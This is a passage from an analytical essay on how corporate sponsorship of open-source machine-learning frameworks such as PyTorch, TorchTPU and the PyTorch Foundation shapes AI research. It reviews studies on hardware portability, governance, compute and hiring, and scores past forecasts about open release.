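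That ratio is probably a poor guide to speed in a long training run. If almost all of the 948 milliseconds went on one-time preparation, such as compiling the operation, ten thousand calls would take about 2.5 seconds on the TPU and 1.6 on the GPU, a ratio of only 1.6. But if the length of the list changed at every call, the TPU might have to recompile each time, and the enormous slowdown would persist. Mince and colleagues mention recompilation and slow data transfer as likely causes but did not separate their effects. Convolution, a much heavier operation, took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU, which also suggests that fixed overhead inflated many of the ratios for short tests.

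The failure rates are more informative, because a function with no kernel fails however long the program runs. With 63 functions, the 44% could easily be off by 12 percentage points, but the gap between PyTorch and JAX is far larger than that. Failure rates were nearly the same on an A100, a more powerful Nvidia GPU, as on the T4, which also suggests that better chips don't fix the software. The study's main weakness now is its age. It used PyTorch 1.12, from 2022, and Google has since replaced the software that connected PyTorch to TPUs.

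### TorchTPU

The poorly performing add-on was PyTorch/XLA, which Google introduced in 2020. It collected operations into a graph before running them, so it lacked true eager execution, and users had to edit their programs to mark the parts for compilation. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, also blames long compile times and difficulty keeping up with changes to PyTorch. Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, conceded in The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier* that access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

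Google began work on a replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025. It announced the project in April 2026, kept it in private beta until the autumn and published the code on 20 October. PyTorch's documentation had already said that TorchTPU would replace PyTorch/XLA once it was public. The user now writes:

```
model.to("tpu")
```

PyTorch then sends each operation directly to TorchTPU. In *TorchTPU*, Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe three forms of eager execution. The first waits for each operation to finish before starting the next, which is slow but makes errors easy to find. The second also sends operations one at a time, but the ordinary processor carries on without waiting. The third merges neighbouring operations as they arrive, such as the multiplication and the relu in the earlier small model. Basile, Ko and colleagues report that this is 50% to more than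 100% faster than the second form.

For the highest speed, the user can have PyTorch capture the whole calculation as a graph. TorchTPU translates the graph into StableHLO, the intermediate representation that XLA takes as input, and XLA compiles it into a program for the TPU.

By the time of the release, TorchTPU supported about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations and ran the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face without special preparation, according to Simpson. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that Google also tested training on up to 8,000 of its Ironwood TPUs and used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity with one eight-billion-parameter model.

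This is a large improvement on a framework in which almost half the sampled functions failed. But the 5,000 models are all popular ones. Mince and colleagues tested individual functions because common models can run well while less common ideas fail. Rerunning their public tests with TorchTPU would show whether unusual code has benefited as much.

Working code may also be slow. Simpson says that changing "cuda" to "tpu" is not enough for peak performance, since a model's design may favour GPUs. Basile and colleagues give an example from attention, where a transformer splits its calculation among several "heads". Designers often fix the width of each head at 64 numbers, but current TPUs are most efficient at 128 or 256. If a chip multiplies in blocks 128 wide, a head of 64 leaves half of each block empty. The user can widen the heads, but must then retrain the model. The hardware has then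 affected a design choice, though a fairly minor one.

Below the framework, the fastest kernels remain specific to TPUs. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that the Ironwood TPU could serve Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, for $0.181 per million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.222 on Nvidia's B200. The comparison assumes the same speed for each user and 8-bit numbers on both chips. Nvidia kept its lead with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't process natively. Preparing the TPU software for this one model took hundreds of hours of engineering, a cost that a company serving a popular model can recover but a student with an unusual model usually can't.

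Other chipmakers are also working to connect PyTorch to their own chips. In the week Google released TorchTPU, Amazon opened a public test version of TorchNeuron, which connects PyTorch to its Trainium chips, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). For mainstream models, PyTorch is clearly less tied to Nvidia than it was when Langenkamp wrote.

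### The ONNX forecast

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell had expected one intermediate representation to become dominant. They gave a 70% chance that it would be ONNX, the open format in the middle of their Wardley map.

The forecast looks wrong so far, at least for research. TorchTPU uses StableHLO, and PyTorch's own compiler for Nvidia GPUs doesn't go through ONNX either. ONNX is still useful for moving a finished model into a product, but that is a different job from developing and training one. The forecast had no deadline or measure of dominance, so whether it counts as false is a matter of judgement. If it does, its Brier score is 0.49, worse than a 50% guess would get. PyTorch did become more portable, but through separate connections to each chip, which somebody has to build and maintain.

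### AI-written kernels and ports

AI systems could make those connections much less work to build. Alongside TorchTPU, Google released AI agents that help developers move their programs to TPUs and fix errors along the way, Сизов reports. AI can also improve the kernels. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, had made a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train its Gemini models 23% faster.

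Porting suits AI well because an agent can check the new version against the old one, running both on the same inputs and comparing their results and speed. TPUs often use a number format with fewer digits, so a correct port may not give identical results. Mince and colleagues traced about a fifth of the TPU failures in PyTorch and TensorFlow to precision. The test has to allow enough difference to accept good kernels but not so much that it accepts faulty ones, and small errors can build up over a long training run.

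If agents can write good kernels in an afternoon, researchers outside the mainstream could benefit most. A large company like Google can already pay engineers to write kernels, but the inventor of something like a capsule convolution often has to accept slow code or give up. So far, though, the results mostly concern popular programs and standard operations, where agents have many examples to learn from. For example, AlphaEvolve's kernel further sped up an established method on Google's own chips.

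Even a perfect kernel is limited by the chip's circuits. A TPU devotes much of its capacity to dense matrix arithmetic and has smaller units for irregular memory access. A method that spends most of its time following scattered links through memory will leave the matrix units idle, whether a person or an AI writes the code. AI-written kernels are therefore likely to reduce dependence on CUDA well before they have much effect on the part of Hooker's hardware lottery that comes from chip design.

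## What corporate sponsors gain, and what limits their influence

Google and Meta pay large teams of engineers to maintain frameworks that anyone, including competitors, can use for free. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give three reasons for this: sponsors can hire contributors, they gain indirect control over the field's tools, and free tools make their existing business more valuable. Google, for example, rents out computing power, so it gains when more people train models. They think TensorFlow's popularity probably also brought users to Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser. They say that sharing PyTorch improved Meta's face recognition and image captioning, but not by how much.

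Start-ups depend more on their open-source tools than large companies do. Meta would still sell advertising if PyTorch disappeared, but Hugging Face built its business around free tools for using language models. The community around those tools gave it employees, testers and customers. In 2022 it began to take in more cash than it spent, by charging customers to train and run models and by consulting for large companies.

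Langenkamp says ideology also plays a role. Travis Oliphant created NumPy, the library most Python programmers use for numerical work, as a public service and against the wishes of advisers and colleagues at Brigham Young University. Soumith Chintala explained Facebook's support for PyTorch by saying that the company's AI laboratory had a single aim, "to solve AI". The companies Hugging Face and H2O.ai speak of democratising AI.

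Oliphant's story is good evidence of conviction because the work went against Oliphant's career interests. The company statements are weaker evidence because each describes something that also helps the business. "Democratising" is also vague. It can mean letting more people use AI, build it, share in its profits or decide how it develops. A company can use a free framework to help more people use and build AI without giving them any say in how it develops.

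### Defaults, direction and research topics

A sponsor could exert influence by setting a framework's defaults, deciding where the project goes next, or changing what researchers study. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell make a reasonable case for the first two, since sponsors pay most of the developers. They offer only a belief about the effect on research topics.

Later research gives firmer evidence that companies control the direction of the projects they sponsor. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Cailean Osborne and colleagues counted commits (saved sets of code changes) up to September 2022. Meta had made 84% of the commits to PyTorch, Google 85% of those to TensorFlow, and Hugging Face 91% of those to Transformers, its library of language models. The next largest contributor to PyTorch was Quansight, a consultancy under contract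 to Meta, so Meta paid for more of the work than its own 84%.

The same researchers sent 350 invitations and interviewed ten outside contributors. One, who worked on PyTorch's support for an employer's GPUs, described regular private meetings with the maintainers about upcoming releases. If a bug in AMD's code slowed the team down, the team would ask Meta to keep AMD to its own part of the codebase, so Meta was settling disputes between rival chipmakers. A TensorFlow contributor knew the plan for one module but not for the whole project, which Google discussed internally. Ten interviews are enough to show that the sponsors had this power, but not how often they used it.

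### What users can refuse

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell point out that a sponsor can't easily impose an unpopular change. They cite what they call an unsuccessful attempt by Facebook to change the licence for React, its free library for building web pages. Facebook did change the licence, though, and the change lasted almost three years. In 2014 it added a clause under which anyone who sued the company over patents would lose the right to use its patents in React. In July 2017 the Apache Software Foundation barred code with this licence from its projects, and in August Facebook refused to give way. In September the founder of WordPress, the software behind more than a quarter of websites, announced plans to drop React. About a week later Facebook gave in and adopted a standard open licence.

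In 2023 Hugging Face put a restrictive licence on its program for serving language models. Osborne and colleagues interviewed someone who worked at a start-up that used the program commercially. That start-up and a handful of other companies forked the program, developing the last open version separately, and the start-up stopped contributing to Hugging Face's other projects. Hugging Face went back to an open licence in 2024.

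Forking a program, or copying its code to develop it separately, works best when the program is small. Anyone may fork PyTorch, but they would have to support every new chip themselves, without the Meta engineers who write most of PyTorch's changes. Sponsors that do more of the work therefore have less to fear from a fork.

Langenkamp's other limit on sponsors' influence is that the most usable tool tends to win, as PyTorch did against TensorFlow. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare this to the success of C over Lisp, a more complete but more complicated programming language. Google had good reason to keep researchers on TensorFlow and couldn't, but those researchers only moved to another company's framework. Competition between sponsors protects users whose needs at least one sponsor wants to meet, but does little for somebody working on automated planning.

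### Hold-up and PyTorch's move to the Linux Foundation

In September 2022 Meta announced that it was handing PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) used the move to test whether a sponsor's control deters other companies. Yue had earlier co-written work with Langenkamp. *Igniting Innovation* distinguishes access rights, which let a company use and modify the technology, from control rights, which let it decide the technology's future. PyTorch's licence was already open, so the move changed only the control rights. Meta's leaders had named control over the technology's future as a reason they originally invested in it, which supports Langenkamp's account of the motive.

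Control of PyTorch matters to other companies because of a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose a chipmaker spends $10 million on kernels that connect its chip to PyTorch and are useless for anything else. If Meta then changes the part of PyTorch they plug into, or stops accepting fixes for them, the chipmaker loses most of its investment. It can keep its own copy of the code, but its customers use the main version. A chipmaker that foresees this will spend less. A company that builds an app with PyTorch faces less risk because it needs only the ordinary commands that every user relies on, and Meta has little reason to break those. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that chipmakers would respond more strongly than app developers and cloud providers once Meta gave up sole control.

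Yue and Nagle's data cover 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. About a third were Meta employees, who made over 70% of the commits. Yue and Nagle used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. They left out April to September 2022 because some companies already knew about the plan. In an average month before April 2022, 11.2% of contributors from outside companies were active. From October 2022, 15.0% were, a rise of 3.9 percentage points. Among contributors with no known company, the share rose by 0.8 points, from 3.6% to 4.4%. Subtracting this leaves 3.1 points that a general growth of interest in PyTorch can't explain, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

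They describe the result as a rise of about 25% in outside companies' participation. They reached that figure by dividing by the later rate. Compared with the earlier rate, the rise is about 35%. Either way the estimate is imprecise, and the 3.1 points are not statistically different from zero. The result for chipmakers is much clearer. These are the monthly rates that the regressions imply:

| Contributors | Active before April 2022 | Active from October 2022 |
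|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 12.4% |

Chipmakers' participation roughly doubled, while participation by app developers and cloud providers fell slightly. Meta's participation rose to nearly 16% during the transition and then dropped back, so the project as a whole gained little.

ChatGPT came out two months after the announcement and could have made all chipmakers more interested in AI software. Yue and Nagle therefore ran the same comparison on TensorFlow, which had stayed with Google, and found no relative increase among chipmakers. This is evidence against a general boom as the explanation, but it doesn't account for changes specific to PyTorch. PyTorch was getting a new compiler at the time, which gave chipmakers more work, and Apple had released support for PyTorch on Mac GPUs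 in May 2022, four months before the announcement. Some of the increase might have happened even if PyTorch had stayed with Meta.

Two details fit the hold-up explanation. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that companies brought questions such as support for different chips to the new board. Nvidia was also the only chipmaker to reduce its contributions, and Yue and Nagle suggest that it had little to fear from Meta because PyTorch needed to run well on the most popular GPUs. The increase in contributions came mainly from chipmakers that had no seat on the first board, so they may have cared less about having a vote than about Meta no longer deciding alone.

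Yue and Nagle disclose that Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, and say that neither had a role in the study. Their finding that the move brought only a small net gain is hardly flattering to the Linux Foundation. The study counts code contributions, which limits its use for Langenkamp's argument more than the funding does. It gives good reason to think that Meta's control affected how much chipmakers invested in PyTorch, but it has no data on how researchers used the resulting software.

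### The PyTorch Foundation in 2026

Meta no longer has sole control over PyTorch's strategy, but it remained important in practice. A board of member companies, initially Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, votes on business matters. Others joined later, including Intel, IBM and Hugging Face. The existing maintainers kept control of technical decisions. As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could complete the last step of adding code to PyTorch, because Meta ran its own products on the newest version and kept the master copy inside the company.

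The PyTorch Foundation says it now hosts other projects besides PyTorch: vLLM, which serves language models; DeepSpeed, which makes training more efficient; and Ray, which spreads work over many machines. A foundation review of 2025 describes a Technical Advisory Council that works alongside the projects' own governance. The foundation also says that Shopify, an online-shopping company, joined as a Platinum member in July 2026.

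This is a real improvement for chipmakers. Google's work with Meta on TorchTPU shows that a company competing directly with Meta in advertising will now invest heavily in PyTorch. The difference is smaller for researchers with unusual methods, because a board of large technology companies will disagree about which chips to favour, but its members all make money from much the same kind of deep learning.

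### Compute, hiring and funding

Companies can also influence research without touching a framework. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in AI papers posted to a large preprint archive up to August 2020. An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into topics, and the three researchers then measured diversity in several ways. One measure takes every pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the research by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

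D = sum of (p_i × p_j × d_ij)

p_i and p_j are the two topics' shares, and d_ij is the distance between the topics, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. For two topics at a distance of 0.8, an even split gives a diversity of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one topic grows to 90%, diversity falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing even as the number of papers rose sharply. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. They mention that large companies sponsor the popular deep-learning packages, but they did not measure the effect of this sponsorship.

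Companies and universities use the same frameworks, so the frameworks might help explain why diversity stalled, but not the gap between the two groups. The gap more likely comes from differences such as computing power, private data and the need to sell something.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide newer evidence on these other routes in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They studied papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024. Foundation-model papers grew from 2% to 35% of accepted papers in those two years. Those that used more computing power tended to receive more citations, though this may be because well-known groups have more of both. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs used.

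The typical paper used four GPUs, far too few to train a large language model from scratch. Most researchers therefore worked with models others had trained, most often Meta's Llama. Llama may give Meta more influence over research than PyTorch does, because researchers can decide what to build with a framework, but those who study Llama start from a design and training data that Meta chose.

Hiring changes who does the research. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. It also found that their later papers tended to be less novel and less influential. Companies may have steered them towards safer topics or kept their best work secret. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by Big Tech were cited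 more, but were also more insular and more likely to favour recent work.

None of these studies separates the effects of one route of influence from those of another, and companies combine them. A doctoral student might learn PyTorch, fine-tune Llama on rented Nvidia GPUs and then take a job at Meta. Because compute and jobs are scarce, a company can choose which researchers get them. A free framework is a less selective way to influence research, even if it reaches more people, because the company can't choose who uses it.

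### Concentration and the release of risky models

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell expected a few firms to end up with the best data tools, along with the largest computers, and saw this as a risk. This concentration might make regulation easier, since governments have managed to regulate electricity monopolies, but they also worried that the firms' capabilities were growing much faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them.

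The other risk comes from open release. If an influential open-source community is careless about publishing powerful systems, they argue, developers of dangerous models, such as one that designs deadly viruses, will be more likely to publish theirs. They add that doubling the number of open models probably more than doubles the danger, because people can combine them. Going from ten models to twenty, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Most pairs would add nothing to a criminal's abilities, though, and one very capable model may matter more than any combination of weak ones. Restricting release to reduce this risk can also worsen the other, since open release is one of the main ways to stop a few firms from holding all the capabilities.

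They gave an 80% chance that none of the five largest publicly disclosed language models would be open-sourced between 2023 and 2027. Whether this forecast holds depends on what "open-sourced" means. Releasing a model's weights lets others download and run it. Open source in the strict sense also requires the training code and enough information about the data for others to build a similar model. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Ant Group released Ling-1T, a model of the same size, in October. Neither company released its full training data.

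"Publicly disclosed" is ambiguous too. Leading American laboratories no longer publish the size of their best models, so outsiders can't tell which five are the largest. Among current models whose size is public, the top five very probably include some with open weights. If open weights count as open source, the forecast has failed, with a Brier score of 0.64, the worst of the five. If only strict open source counts, it is still on course and would score 0.04. The first reading seems fairer, because in 2022 most people in the field called a model open-source if they could download it, and the two authors were writing about the danger of people getting hold of powerful models. They did not foresee that companies would spend enormous sums training such models and then give the weights away.

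Their last forecast gave a 70% chance that in 2027 the three most popular platforms for data tools would be largely proprietary or would keep a crucial part closed. They reasoned that a system handling as much data as Tesla's self-driving programme was unlikely to become public, while tools for small experiments might. They did not say how they would measure popularity, but the forecast will probably come true, which would give it a score of 0.09. Scale AI's labelling platform is proprietary, and Databricks sells a partly closed platform built around the open-source program Spark. The forecast's wording made this outcome likely, since a company that gives away everything crucial has little left to sell. The same forecast about libraries would probably have been wrong, because researchers still do much of their everyday data work in free tools such as NumPy and pandas.
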